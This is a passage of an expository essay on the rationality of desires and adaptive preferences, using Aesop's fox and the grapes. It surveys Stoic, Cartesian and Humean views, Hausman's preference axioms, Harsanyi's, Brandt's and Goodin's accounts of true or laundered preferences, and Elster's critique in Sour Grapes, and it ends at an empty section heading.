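# Rational desires, adaptive preferences and the correction of "irrational" preferences

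## What it means to call a desire rational

Philosophers and economists call desires, like beliefs and actions, rational or irrational, but they disagree about what could make a desire irrational. On one ancient view, it is a mistake to want what one cannot get, and a sensible person fits her desires to her circumstances. Others consider a desire irrational only if it rests on a false belief or conflicts with the person's other desires, and some look at how the desire arose. The question matters in practice to economists because much of welfare economics is advice on how to give people more of what they prefer, and some preferences seem confused.

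Adaptive preferences are preferences that form or change because of what someone can or cannot obtain. The usual illustration is Aesop's fable of the fox and the grapes. A hungry fox jumps for a bunch of grapes, fails to reach it, and leaves saying that the grapes are sour. The change benefits the fox in one respect, because it no longer suffers from wanting something out of reach. But the fox has no evidence that the grapes are sour, since its failed jump showed only that they were too high.

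The fable raises the question of whether a desire is rational because it fits what a person can get. A separate question is whether someone modelling a person's wants may leave out preferences that look irrational, or whether that discards part of what the person is after. Both questions matter for policy. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster pointed out that a utilitarian, who judges policies by how far they satisfy people's wants, would see no loss in keeping the grapes from a fox who thinks they are sour.

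### Ranking what one cannot have

A desire has a single object: the fox wants the grapes. A preference compares two options: the fox prefers grapes to berries. Economists work mostly with preferences, and Hausman (2023), in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, sets out the standard account. Let X be the set of all the options an agent can rank, and write x ≽ y if the agent either prefers x to y or is indifferent between them. Two axioms do most of the work:

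- Completeness: for any x and y in X, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both.
- Transitivity: for any x, y and z in X, if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.

Suppose that Jill, a shopper in Hausman's illustration, prefers bread to a banana and a banana to an apple. Completeness requires that she also prefer either the bread or the apple to the other, or be indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that she prefer the bread. If she preferred the apple to the bread, her preferences would run in a circle, and she would have no best choice among the three foods because she would always prefer another to the one she picked.

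A utility function assigns a number u(x) to each option so that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. For Jill's three foods the numbers 3, 2 and 1 will do, and so will 100, 7 and 0, because only their order matters. Hausman insists that utility in this sense is not pleasure or usefulness, nor some further thing that people pursue. It only marks an option's place in the ranking. (With finitely many options, completeness and transitivity guarantee that such a function exists. Infinite sets need an extra continuity condition.)

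A desire for something unobtainable breaks no axiom of standard choice theory. Suppose the shop has run out of bread, so Jill's feasible set F, the options she can actually obtain, has shrunk to the banana and the apple. A rational chooser takes an option in F that she ranks at least as high as everything else in F, so Jill takes the banana. She still prefers bread, which is consistent with both axioms because neither refers to F. Completeness even requires her to rank the bread whether or not she can buy it. People also have preferences about things no one can choose. In Hausman's example, a man called Marty may prefer that no hurricane strike Puerto Rico.

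If anything, the standard theory counts slightly against the fox. In *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, a long assessment of Elster's work, Mongin (1991) observes that the vocabulary of preferences and feasible sets implies that the two are independent. If Jill prefers the banana to the apple when there is no bread, a delivery of bread should not make her prefer the apple. Mongin notes that some adaptive preferences violate this condition. The fox's opinion of the grapes plainly depends on whether it can reach them, but it is unclear how serious a fault that is. Economists hold preferences fixed largely so that they can trace changes in choice to changes in the feasible set, which they could not do if preferences changed at the same time. Hausman sees nothing irrational in a change of preference as such. A fox with one consistent ranking before the jump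 and a different consistent ranking afterwards satisfies completeness and transitivity at both times.

*Introduction and sketch of the main argument* (2012) describes the theory as usually formulated in terms of maximizing an ordering over the feasible alternatives, which leaves out the missing bread. *Rational choice* offers a definition that includes it, on which a person prefers A to B if she is disposed to take A when B is the only alternative. Jill can have that disposition towards bread even when the shop has none. The definition works less well for remote possibilities. Mongin accepts that consumers can evaluate baskets of goods they can't afford, but he is uneasy about extending this to whatever is logically possible, such as a form of society in which nobody has yet lived. It is hard to say what someone is disposed to choose in such a case, and harder for an observer to find out.

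### The case for wanting less

The classic argument for fitting desires to circumstances comes from the Stoics. Epictetus says in *The Handbook* that someone who does not get what she desires is disappointed, and someone who runs into what she was trying to avoid is wretched. A person who shuns only those undesirable things that she can control will never run into anything she shuns, whereas a person who shuns sickness, death or poverty risks misery. Epictetus concludes that one should stop being averse to anything outside one's power. The advice does not apply to aversions to things within one's power, since nothing outside the person can frustrate them.

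Descartes took up the idea in the seventeenth century. The third maxim of the provisional moral code in his *Discourse on Method* was to try to conquer himself rather than fortune, and to change his desires rather than the order of the world. Robertson (2020), in *The Stoicism of Descartes*, finds a markedly Stoic flavour in the maxim, and Descartes thought he had found the secret of those ancient philosophers who were happy in spite of pain and poverty. He held that the will naturally desires only what the understanding presents as in some way possible, which is why nobody grieves over not possessing the kingdoms of China or Mexico, or not having wings. Someone who learns to regard all external goods as equally far beyond his power will therefore stop longing for health when he is sick and for freedom when he is in prison, though Descartes admits that this takes long discipline and frequent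 meditation.

Descartes leaves more room for ambition than his maxim alone suggests. He holds that only our thoughts are entirely in our power, but that we should first do our best about external things and count as impossible only what our best efforts have failed to secure. He also keeps the desire to cultivate his reason and get nearer to the truth, and his whole moral code was meant to serve that desire.

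Descartes and Epictetus both promise contentment, which is a reason to be rid of a desire but does not show that the desire was a mistake. A drug that removed the desire would deserve the same recommendation. Descartes's method also depends on a belief that may be false. A sick man may recover, though he cannot grow wings, and many prisoners do go free. Someone who calms himself by treating recovery as impossible is in this respect not so far from the fox. Epictetus's argument avoids this problem because it needs only the premise that recovery is not in the patient's control, which is often true.

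The Stoic does differ from the fox in changing his desires on purpose, and Elster accordingly distinguishes deliberate character planning from preferences that change without a person's awareness. According to an epigraph in *Sour Grapes* that draws the same contrast, the fox's verdict would be good Buddhism if it had not come from an illusion about the grapes, since the illusion a Buddhist should expose is that of desire itself.

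### Hume's two exceptions

The Stoic advice belongs to a longer tradition of thinking that reason ought to govern the passions. David Hume attacks this whole tradition in *Of the influencing motives of the will*. Mattey's commentary on that text, which has the same title, traces the tradition back at least to Plato's *Republic* and names the Stoics as its most prominent advocates.

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume first argues that reasoning alone never moves anyone to act. Reasoning discovers relations between ideas or between causes and effects, and neither discovery matters to a person who is indifferent to the things related. A merchant, for example, adds up his accounts because he wants to pay a debt or go to market. Hume concludes that reason cannot hold a passion back either, because only something that could move a person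 to act on its own could oppose a passion. He also argues that a passion cannot contradict reason, because contradiction requires a representation that fails to match its object. A belief can be wrong because it represents the world, but a passion represents nothing. A man's anger no more represents something else than his thirst does, or his being over five feet tall.

Hume allows two senses in which people may still call a passion unreasonable. It may rest on the supposition that something exists which does not, or the person may choose means that are insufficient for the end. Otherwise anything goes. It is not contrary to reason, he writes, to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger, or to prefer what one admits to be one's own lesser good. Even in the two exceptional cases the fault strictly lies in the judgment that accompanies the passion. A man longs for a fruit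 because he thinks it delicious, and when somebody convinces him of his mistake the longing stops without any struggle. (Later writers built on a similar thought when they defined a person's true preferences as those she would have with full information and sound reasoning.)

Hume's test gives a different result for the fox than the Stoics' does. A fox that wants ripe grapes and knows it cannot reach them has made no error. A fox that keeps jumping at a vine far above its head has chosen insufficient means. Once it learns this, it will stop wanting to jump, but it can still want the grapes, because that desire never depended on the jumping. The fox of the fable does worst by Hume's test, because its new dislike rests on a false supposition about the fruit.

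Hume can also explain why the Stoics believed that reason governs desire. Some passions, such as the general appetite for good, are so calm that people mistake them for reason, and what we call strength of mind is calm passions prevailing over violent ones. On this account, a man who talks himself out of wanting riches for the sake of a quiet life has let one desire outweigh another. He may do so, but he cannot claim that reason required it.

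Whether a false belief makes a desire irrational is disputed. Parfit (2001) separates two questions that Hume's test treats as one: what we have most reason to want, which depends on the facts, and what it is rational for us to want, which depends on our beliefs. The man who longs for a fruit that is in fact disgusting has no reason, as far as taste goes, to want it, but his longing may still be rational if he had good grounds for expecting the fruit to taste good.

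### Content, fit and origin

People who call a desire irrational may be objecting to what the person desires, to how the desire fits with her other desires, or to how she acquired it. Hume rules out the first kind of objection, and economists mostly follow him. Hausman gives the example of Peter, who prefers a side of mouse droppings to carrots. On this view, that preference can't be criticized as irrational on its own. If Peter also prefers being healthy to being unhealthy, his preference for the droppings is irrational because it conflicts with his preference for health.

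Inconsistency among preferences does not show which preference is at fault. Peter could restore consistency by giving up the droppings or by ceasing to care about his health, and either change would satisfy the axioms. A modeler who deletes the taste for droppings is relying on a judgment about what matters more to Peter, or about what ought to matter more to him.

Sometimes it is unclear whether preferences are inconsistent at all. Hausman describes Jack, who prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, which violates transitivity. But if "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z" count as two different outcomes, his preferences are no longer intransitive. One could redescribe any set of preferences this way, so the axiom rules nothing out without a rule about which differences count. Hausman reports John Broome's proposal to distinguish outcomes only where they differ in a way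 that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. This requires a judgment about the content of preferences, which the consistency axioms had seemed to make unnecessary.

Elster calls a theory of rationality "thin" if it requires only consistency. His own "broad" theory also requires that a desire arose in the right way, and in *Sour Grapes* he proposes that autonomy is to desires what good judgment is to beliefs. The fox in the fable shows why someone might want this extra test. It stops wanting the grapes because it cannot reach them, yet its preference for going without them may be consistent with everything else it wants.

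### Wishing, hoping and intending

The word "want" covers several attitudes, and a critic of someone's wants needs to be clear which is meant. A pianist who knows she has permanently lost the use of one hand may wish that she could play her favourite two-handed concerto again, and she makes no mistake in wishing it. If she hopes to play it, she must think there is some chance of recovery, and her hope is only as reasonable as that belief. If she intends to play it, she is committed to finding means and arranging other plans around the goal, so she would be practising and booking a hall for a concert that she knows cannot take place. Such an intention looks irrational even by Hume's undemanding standard, because no means are sufficient for the end. Perhaps nobody can strictly intend what she is certain she cannot do, but then the pianist is confused about her own state of mind, which is also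 a failure of rationality.

Jill's preference for bread is closest to a wish, since she can rank an option without any prospect of getting it. Stoic desire is stronger. In George Long's translation, desire for Epictetus contains the "profession (hope)" of obtaining its object, which explains why he thinks failure must bring unhappiness. The Stoic and the economist therefore seem to conflict partly because they use different concepts. Epictetus could perhaps let Jill rank bread first as long as she does not count on getting any. The remaining conflict is about whether to keep a wish that hurts, and consistency has no bearing on that.

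Ideals are a harder case for the rule that one should not aim at the impossible. The philosopher of science Larry Laudan rejected impossible goals as irrational. Cíntora (2006) replies in *Are Impossible Goals Rational?* that a valuable goal nobody can reach may still be rational to pursue if people can approach it without a known limit. A perfectly accurate measurement would be such a goal, because each improvement is worth having and no one knows where the improvements must stop. This reasoning does not apply to the fox, because there is a limit to how high it can jump and a near miss feeds it no better than a jump that falls well short.

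## Explicit preferences, true preferences and proposals to correct people's wants

A consistency test does not correct most mistaken wants, because a person can be consistent and still badly misinformed. From the 1970s onwards, several philosophers and economists looked for a way to correct such wants without replacing the person's values with an adviser's. Most of them built on the idea behind Hume's fruit example and asked what someone would want if she knew all the relevant facts and reasoned well about them.

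### One patient and three preferences

The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, describes a man called Ron who has a bad case of pneumonia. Medicine A would be best for him, but Ron believes that medicine B is better, although B is useless against his type of pneumonia. Suppose, to extend the example, that Ron also hates swallowing tablets and leaves whatever the doctor gives him in a drawer. He now has three different rankings of the same options:

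- His explicit preference, the one he states and consciously endorses, is for B over A, and for either over no medicine.
- His manifest preference, the one his behaviour shows, is for no medicine over either.
- His true preference, the one he would have with full information and sound reasoning, is for A over both alternatives. (This assumes that he cares more about recovering than about avoiding tablets.)

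A doctor who goes by what Ron says he wants will prescribe something useless, and one who goes by how he behaves will leave him untreated. For some purposes, though, the manifest preference is the right one to use, such as when a pharmacist wants to predict whether Ron will finish the packet. True preferences are also the hardest to find out, because nobody can observe what Ron would want under conditions that don't hold, which is why Harsanyi calls them theoretical constructs.

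Harsanyi uses "actual preferences" to cover both what people say they want and what they choose, which works as long as the two agree. In an addict they often don't. Harsanyi thinks a drug addict's true preference is to give up the drug if he concludes after careful reflection that he would be better off without it and seems serious about this, for example because he seeks medical help. This holds even if he seldom resists the urge. If the same reflection leads him to carry on, then that is his true preference. Harsanyi applies the rule to painkillers too, and mentions that Freud refused strong ones in his last illness because he would rather suffer than think less clearly.

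### Harsanyi's three conditions

Harsanyi had defined true preferences in an earlier essay, *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, which Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*. A person's true preferences are those he would have if he had all the relevant factual information, reasoned as carefully as possible, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice.

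The information condition covers Ron's belief about medicine B. Nobody needs to know everything to choose a medicine, but the definition includes no rule for deciding which facts are relevant. The reasoning condition covers people who have the facts but draw the wrong conclusion from them. For example, a borrower may know the terms of two loans, add up the payments wrongly and prefer the more expensive one.

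The condition about states of mind excludes preferences that someone has only while a strong emotion hinders rational choice, such as a furious employee's wish to resign on the spot. Harsanyi goes further than Hume, who faulted only the judgment behind a passion, because this condition can exclude the wish even if the employee has every fact right. Discounting his anger requires some prior idea of what rational choice is like, and the employee could object that the anger is as much his own as the calm that follows it.

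Harsanyi needed the definition for a kind of utilitarianism that aims to satisfy people's preferences rather than to maximize pleasure. He held that only a person's own wants and preferences can ultimately determine what is good for that person, a principle he calls preference autonomy. But he also thought it absurd that we should be as obliged to help people satisfy utterly unreasonable wants as reasonable ones. Utilitarians who value pleasure can dismiss a want as irrational if its object would bring no pleasure. Harsanyi had given up any such external standard, so he had to find a standard among the person's own preferences. He takes the statement that somebody wants what is bad for him to mean that the want conflicts with his own deeper preferences.

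Harsanyi excludes preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice from his calculation of social utility, even when they are true preferences. He argues that our obligations to other people rest on general goodwill and sympathy, which cannot oblige us to help one person hurt another out of malice. This exclusion is moral and has no bearing on whether a preference is rational. A calm, careful and well-informed sadist can meet all three conditions for a true preference. A prediction of what he will do, or a description of what he wants, must therefore include his sadism, even if a legislator disregards it. In a note, Harsanyi says that utilitarians would gain a great deal from a sound way of telling legitimate interests from illegitimate ones, but he leaves that problem for another occasion.

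In his later paper Harsanyi adds that preferences must be genuine. He thinks a neurotic who compulsively washes his hands dozens of times a day acts against his own true preferences. People may also profess a fashionable taste for so long that they no longer know what they like. An informed preference can still fail this requirement, since the hand-washer may know that his hands are clean.

### Brandt's test

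The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a more mechanical procedure, which he called cognitive psychotherapy, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). Sennett warns in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* against confusing it with any actual school of therapy. The person repeatedly calls the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Nobody may influence her through prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments or artificial relaxation, because Brandt wants only facts and logic to affect what she desires. The facts come from the science of the day and from publicly accessible evidence, as Velleman (1988) explains in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*. Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive this procedure and irrational if it would not.

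Brandt concentrates on desires for things for their own sake. A desire for a mere means clearly changes once the person learns that the means won't work. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a critical discussion of his theory, describes a desire that could fail his test. A twenty-year-old knows that at sixty she will greatly fear dying from lung cancer, but sixty seems too far away to worry about. Because she already knows this, telling her again would add nothing. Brandt's procedure would have her picture the illness in detail, many times, and at moments when she feels like smoking. If that would extinguish her desire to smoke, the desire is irrational now, whether or not she ever goes through the procedure.

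Sennett describes an alcoholic who goes on drinking even though his family has left him, he has lost his job and his friends avoid him. He faces the relevant facts every day and the craving persists, so it is rational by Brandt's definition. Brandt saw that his theory had results of this kind, and he accepted that desires people learn so firmly in early life that nothing can extinguish them qualify as rational. Sennett considers this a serious mistake, because compulsive drinking seems to be as clear an example of irrationality as there could be.

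The trouble arises partly because Brandt calls a desire rational merely because it is not irrational. Sennett suggests adding a middle category, so that a desire is irrational if facts and logic would alter it, rational if they would create or strengthen it, and nonrational if they would have no effect. The alcoholic's craving would then be nonrational, which seems a better description. But Brandt could no longer assume that any desires are rational, and he needed some to be, because he hoped to replace "good" with "rationally desired".

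Harsanyi would probably judge the alcoholic differently from Brandt. He would ask for the man's considered judgment about whether to go on drinking, and if the man sincerely wants to stop, stopping is his true preference, even if the craving persists. The two verdicts are compatible because Brandt judges a single desire, while Harsanyi judges how the man ranks his options.

### Goodin's laundered preferences

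In *Laundering preferences*, Goodin (1986) proposes that policymakers filter people's preferences before adding them up. If they count only utility, they cannot distinguish the benefit a starving person gets from food from the benefit he gets from indulging his sadism. The usual remedy is to give potential victims rights, which rule out certain outcomes whatever people prefer. Goodin thinks policymakers can often justify filtering by appeal to people's own preferences, if they consider why people want what they want and what else they want.

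Three of his grounds concern a single person. One is that people choose with incomplete information, or without a vivid idea of the alternatives, so a policymaker may set aside a choice that misrepresents what the chooser prefers. Another is that people have preferences about their preferences. If a smoker wishes he had no craving for cigarettes, ignoring the craving respects one of his own preferences.

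Goodin extends this to preferences that a person has never acknowledged. He uses the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's example of a driver who refuses to fasten his seat belt although he is fully and vividly aware of the risk. Whatever the driver's plans, he presumably needs his health to carry them out. Goodin concludes that the driver has an implicit preference for safety, which may override his stated preference.

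Goodin's remaining grounds apply to decisions that people make together. They might agree to give up their meddlesome preferences about one another's lives, provided everyone else does too. He also follows Harsanyi in arguing that sympathy is the reason for counting people's preferences at all, and that sympathy can hardly require us to count a wish for someone's suffering.

The appeal to preferences about preferences needs more support. If preferences differed only in strength, a strong craving ought to outweigh a faint wish to be rid of it. Goodin concedes this in a note, and says that favouring the wish requires a further idea, such as the person's self-image or self-respect. His argument about implicit preferences is riskier still. The driver's reluctance passes Brandt's test, since he already has the facts vividly in mind. Goodin overrules him because of an inference about his life plans,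 but a driver who cares more about comfort than about a small reduction in risk may not be inconsistent. Goodin also argues that a sadist implicitly prefers policies that respect human dignity, because kicking a man is more satisfying than kicking a dog only while society recognizes the man's greater dignity. But a sadist who just enjoys causing pain has no such interest.

Goodin thinks that people also do some of this filtering themselves. He reports that anthropologists saw Thai villagers vote on public works differently from how they had said they would, because they came to care more about the community during the village meetings. Neither preference need involve a mistake, so it is unclear which was a villager's true preference.

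### Why an informed preference should count for more

Correcting a mistake about means is easy to justify. Regan (1985), in *On Preferences and Promises*, describes Jones, who wants to go to Chicago to see his friend Brown without knowing that Brown has moved to Los Angeles. Jones loses nothing he cares about if we ignore his wish to visit Chicago. But Brandt's test also applies to what people want for its own sake. Regan imagines an adult who wants artistic achievement because, as a child, she misunderstood what would please her parents. If dwelling on this fact would extinguish her ambition, the ambition is irrational by Brandt's definition, even if it has become the centre of her life. Regan asks what good it would do her to satisfy the preferences she would have after such reflection while frustrating the ones she actually has.

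Regan raises two objections to favoring well-informed preferences on the ground that people enjoy life more when they act on them. First, acting on them does not always make life more enjoyable, because reflection may destroy a preference that a person could have satisfied and leave her with one she can't. Second, the argument treats enjoyment as the real good. Philosophers turned to preference satisfaction because they doubted that experiences were all that mattered, so they cannot use the quality of experience to decide which preferences to satisfy.

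In the late 1990s the economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that Harsanyi's reasons for discounting ignorant and spurious preferences apply just as well to some informed ones, because people have inborn or acquired tendencies to be irrational. They may give too little weight to their future welfare, or act in ways that serve their biological fitness at the expense of their welfare. Information may not correct these tendencies. Someone may know exactly how poor she will be at seventy and still prefer to spend her money now. Ng would discount her preference too. He concludes that happiness is ultimately what matters, although he allows that governments may often do best in practice to follow people's preferences.

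Ng has a further argument from altruism. Suppose that Ann wants Ben to do well but feels no happier when he does. If a policymaker adds Ann's preference to Ben's own welfare, then Ben's welfare counts twice. (If Ben's success does make Ann happier, her happiness is a separate benefit and Ng counts it.)

Ng's first step is persuasive, because it is hard to see why Harsanyi should discount a preference that rests on a false belief but keep one that rests on an inborn bias. But saying that someone cares too little about her future requires a standard of how much is enough. Ng uses happiness as the standard and so gives up preference autonomy. Harsanyi had rejected that standard because people want real success and love rather than the illusion of them, and because parents who make sacrifices for their children care mainly about the children's happiness, not their own.

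### The informed self as an adviser

A full-information account identifies a person's good with what she would want if she were fully informed. Loeb (1995) describes such theories as enormously popular. The simplest versions face a difficulty because an informed person has different needs. Someone who knows every street in a city has no use for a map, but a map may still be useful to a visitor.

The philosopher Peter Railton avoids this difficulty. In the definition that Loeb quotes, a person's good is what he would want himself to want, or to pursue, if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information and without errors of reasoning. The informed self acts as an adviser and can recommend the map. Fanciullo's *On Sense and Preference* raises the worry that satisfying the preferences of a perfectly rational self might leave the actual person cold or even upset her. Railton's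 version helps with this too, because a good adviser would take her reactions into account.

Railton still has to assume that such an adviser would give definite advice. Velleman's objection to Brandt, that the same facts can be represented in many ways, casts doubt on this. The twenty-year-old can think of lung cancer as a percentage, as a shadow on an X-ray or as a scene at her own bedside. The bedside scene may put her off smoking when the percentage does not. Requiring the most vivid representation doesn't help much, because she can also vividly imagine the pleasure of a cigarette. Her informed desires may then depend on which representations she used, and facts and logic do not determine which ones she should use.

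Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the whole approach is unworkable. To compare different lives, an adviser would need to know what each is like for the person living it. For example, a woman might be choosing between a secluded religious life and a career in a big city. A nun's experience of seclusion may depend partly on never having acquired a taste for anything else, and nobody can have that experience while remembering twenty years of city life. If the woman tried the two lives in turn, her memory of the first would affect her experience of the second, but if she forgot the first, she could not compare them. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's claim that the limitations the theory removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Rosati (1995) similarly argues in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* that no single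 point of view could take in all the lives a person might lead.

These objections are most convincing for choices between whole ways of life. Ron's adviser needs to know which medicine works and perhaps what it is like to be short of breath, and one person can easily know both. So the critics give good reason to doubt that everyone has a complete set of true preferences, but their objections don't rule out correcting particular mistakes.

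Rosati also doubts that an informed self would have any authority over the actual one. According to Norlin's (1995) review, she argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, describes Rosati's complaint that full-information accounts identify people with their current motivations, although people may have ideals that conflict with these. A timid man who would like to be brave might not trust the advice of a better-informed timid man. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are themselves among his motivations, so the adviser would share them. This reply seems right about the timid man, but it is less help to someone who never formed an ideal because nothing in her life suggested it.

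We usually trust advisers because they know facts that don't depend on their opinion, as a doctor knows about pneumonia. According to a passage quoted in *Against utilitarianism*, a forum discussion of Sobel's paper, most defenders of informed desires cannot give this reason for trusting the informed self, because they hold that its response makes something good for the person rather than being evidence that it is good. They therefore need another answer to Regan's question of why more information should improve an ultimate preference.

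True preferences may also fail to measure welfare, even when we know them. Fanciullo points out that someone may rationally prefer to suffer a harm in another person's place. Her perfectly rational self might prefer the same, but satisfying the preference need not make her better off. This counts against economists' use of true preferences (which they often call "latent preferences") to measure well-being, but not against using them to describe what she is trying to achieve.

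### A desire that has adapted to deprivation

In their introduction, Sen and Williams observe that a person under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom, or may fail to desire it because of inexperience or social conditioning. A labourer who has spent his life on an estate he may not leave, for example, might no longer want to live anywhere else.

If he has lost interest because he wrongly believes that everyone outside is starving, Harsanyi's information condition would probably restore the desire, just as the fox would want the grapes again if it learned that they were ripe. If he is too frightened to think about leaving, the condition about states of mind might have the same effect. But he may be calm, have a fair idea of life elsewhere, know that he will never see it, and have stopped caring. Nothing in Harsanyi's definition then clearly counts against his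 preference. Harsanyi's psychology even suggests a fairly favourable view of how the preference formed. Harsanyi holds that our drives weaken when acting on them leads to frustration, and that this mostly benefits us because it stops us from repeating what doesn't work.

Brandt's test has a stranger result. Under this test, the labourer's contentment is rational if he learned it so early and firmly that no information would remove it. If he still longs to leave, the facts he would have to picture, vividly and repeatedly, presumably include the locked gate. If picturing the gate would end his longing, the longing was irrational, and adapting to the estate would correct it.

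Railton's adviser might reach a similar conclusion, because he has to say what the labourer should want given his actual situation. He could sensibly recommend not wanting to leave, as Epictetus would have. By Ng's standard, the adaptation is an improvement if it makes the labourer happier. Goodin could object more easily, because freedom of movement, like health, is useful for many different plans, and a policymaker could infer that the labourer has an implicit preference for it. But the same kind of inference was used to overrule the driver, and it is weak if the labourer has already fitted all his plans to the estate.

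Elster objects that the labourer stopped wanting to leave because he could not, but this does not matter in itself on any of these tests. Sen and Williams also raise a deeper objection to relying on desires, which is that something can be valuable even if nobody desires it. If they are right, freedom may be valuable to the labourer even though no correction of his preferences would lead him to want it.

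## Elster's argument against desires that bend to the feasible set

Elster holds that it matters why the labourer stopped wanting to leave. He argued this in an essay in Sen and Williams's collection, and a slightly different version became a chapter of *Sour Grapes* a year later. Elster asks why utilitarians should judge policies by people's wants if the lack of an option may already have shaped those wants. The labourer is content only because the gate is locked, yet his contentment seems to count in favour of keeping it locked.

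The problem extends beyond utilitarianism. According to Elster (1986), standard social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, assumes that people's preferences do not causally depend on the set of alternatives. He thinks the problem also affects John Rawls's theory of justice, which compares people's shares of "primary goods", such as income and liberty, that are useful for almost any plan of life. If one bundle contains more income and another more liberty, Elster thinks Rawls has to use people's preferences to judge which is better, and those preferences may have adapted.

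### Between consistency and goodness

The labourer is rational under the thin theory, which requires only consistency. He believes he cannot leave, prefers the estate to the town, and stays.

Elster thinks rationality requires more than consistency, and his reason is easiest to see with beliefs. A man's beliefs about a conspiracy against him may be perfectly consistent even if he has no evidence for any of them. Rational beliefs don't have to be true, though, because a careful detective can follow good evidence to the wrong suspect. We expect the detective to have good judgment, meaning that the evidence should shape his beliefs.

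Elster looks for a similar middle position for desires, though he admits that this is more controversial. In a passage that Mongin quotes, he writes that "the requirement of consistency is too weak, that of ethical goodness too strong". Autonomy is meant to be the requirement between them. A desire can be autonomous and wicked, as a calm and well-informed sadist's may be. The labourer's wish to stay at home is harmless, but Elster doesn't consider it autonomous, because the locked gate produced it and the labourer had no part in forming it.

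Elster offers no definition of autonomy. He can list many processes that produce non-autonomous wants, but he says he is not confident that a want is autonomous just because none of them produced it. He therefore devotes much of the essay to distinguishing the fox's case from similar ones.

### Other ways for wants to change

One of these is learning. Suppose farm workers earn less than factory workers and still prefer the country. The economist Amartya Sen had suggested that their reluctance to move deserves less weight if they would come to like the city once they lived there. Elster replies that this depends on why they would come to like it. A worker who has learned what city life is like will keep his new preference if he has to go back to the farm, but one who has only got used to the city will get used to the farm again. Elster knows that reversibility is an imperfect test, since addictions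 are also hard to reverse and further learning can undo earlier learning.

Utilitarians can accommodate learning by giving more weight to the preferences of people who have tried both city and country life. They could arrange trial periods, though Elster suspects that people who spent every second year of childhood in the countryside would end up better informed but with less character. Habituation is harder for utilitarians to accommodate. If living in the country makes people prefer the country and living in the city makes them prefer the city, then people's preferences after a move will justify it in either direction, and a planner need not consult anybody's preferences before deciding.

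Elster calls preferences counteradaptive when they move away from what a person has, as when someone prefers London when he lives in Paris and Paris when he lives in London. Such preferences can harm the person who holds them. Following the economist von Weizsäcker, Elster describes someone who counts any change as an improvement if it gives him more of whatever he has least of. Suppose he starts with 1/2 a loaf of bread and 3/2 bottles of wine. He is short of bread, so he accepts a trade that leaves him with 3/4 of a loaf and 1/2 a bottle. Now he is short of wine, so he accepts 1/4 of a loaf and 3/4 of a bottle. He counted both trades as improvements, but they left him with half of what he started with. Elster thinks these preferences raise fewer ethical difficulties than the fox's, because someone who loses them becomes both more autonomous and better off.

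In precommitment a person deliberately restricts her own feasible set. Some couples, for example, marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. They wanted to stay together before they restricted their options, whereas the fox's preference resulted from the restriction. Over time, though, a couple may come to want to stay together only because leaving has become so hard, and Elster notes that other couples avoid marriage for this reason. He also considers what came first in cases of oppression. Drawing on the historian Paul Veyne, he argues that subjects who glorify their ruler may have learned to do so after they submitted, in which case their admiration does not show that they chose to submit.

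Elster thinks subjects become content because permanent frustration is psychologically intolerable to them. The political theorist Steven Lukes's view of power suggests instead that the ruler instilled their admiration. Lukes called it the supreme exercise of power to make others have the desires one wants them to have. Elster agrees that rulers gain from contented subjects, but he thinks this gain does not explain the contentment.

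Wishful thinking also reduces frustration, but it changes how someone perceives a situation, while adaptation changes how she evaluates it. An employee who fails to get a promotion may falsely tell himself that his superiors fear his ability, or he may change his preference and decide that the top job isn't worth having. The fox is a slightly awkward example for Elster's theory because it seems to be engaging in wishful thinking, though it could have stopped wanting the grapes, as Richard Holton points out in his preface to a later edition of *Sour Grapes*.

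### Downgrading the grapes or upgrading the berries

Character planning resembles the fox's case most closely, since the Stoic also ends up wanting only what he can get. Elster distinguishes them in two ways. The Stoic acts deliberately, on a desire about his own desires, whereas what Elster calls a drive changes the fox's preference. The fox also typically downgrades what it can't have, while a character planner tries to upgrade what he can have. For example, a man in a less than perfect marriage can dwell on the defects of the women who turned him down or cultivate the good points of the one who accepted him.

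Elster concludes that character planning is better for welfare than unintended adaptation, because it tends to upgrade the options within reach rather than downgrade those out of reach. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a fox values grapes it can't reach at 8 and berries it can reach at 5. The gap of 3 causes its frustration. The fox can close the gap by lowering the grapes to 5 or by raising the berries to 8. Either way it no longer minds missing the grapes, but it gets 8 from eating the berries if it upgrades them and only 5 if it downgrades the grapes. Elster adds that unintended adaptation tends to overshoot. A fox that lowers the grapes to 2 would refuse them even if somebody gave them to it.

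Mongin objects that ordinary utility theory cannot express this difference because it has no absolute zero. In the example, the upgraded values are 8 for both fruits and the downgraded values are 5 for both, so the two cases differ only by 3 added to every utility. In standard theory, such an addition changes nothing. Elster therefore needs a scale with a fixed point, perhaps the value of going hungry, that stays the same while the fox's tastes change. That is plausible for foxes and berries, but it is much less clear what could serve as the fixed point for someone whose whole outlook has changed.

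The criterion of intention is also hard to apply in some cases. Mongin describes a soldier who asks to go to the front. The soldier restricts his options, as in precommitment, and may also hope that combat will make him brave. If he becomes indifferent to danger, he planned the result but relied on an unconscious process to produce it. If he becomes excessively indifferent, it is unclear whether his case supports Elster's claim about overshooting, since overshooting was supposed to distinguish unplanned changes from planned ones.

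Elster agrees with Leibniz that some unease is essential to happiness, and he thinks a sensible planner would keep his wants somewhat beyond his means. He also came to think that people have less power to plan their characters than he had once supposed. In the preface to *Sour Grapes*, he calls it hubris to believe that one can be master of one's soul. An insomniac cannot fall asleep by trying hard to, and a rejected lover who checks every hour whether he has stopped caring will probably find that he still cares.

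### Why complete adaptation leaves nothing to choose by

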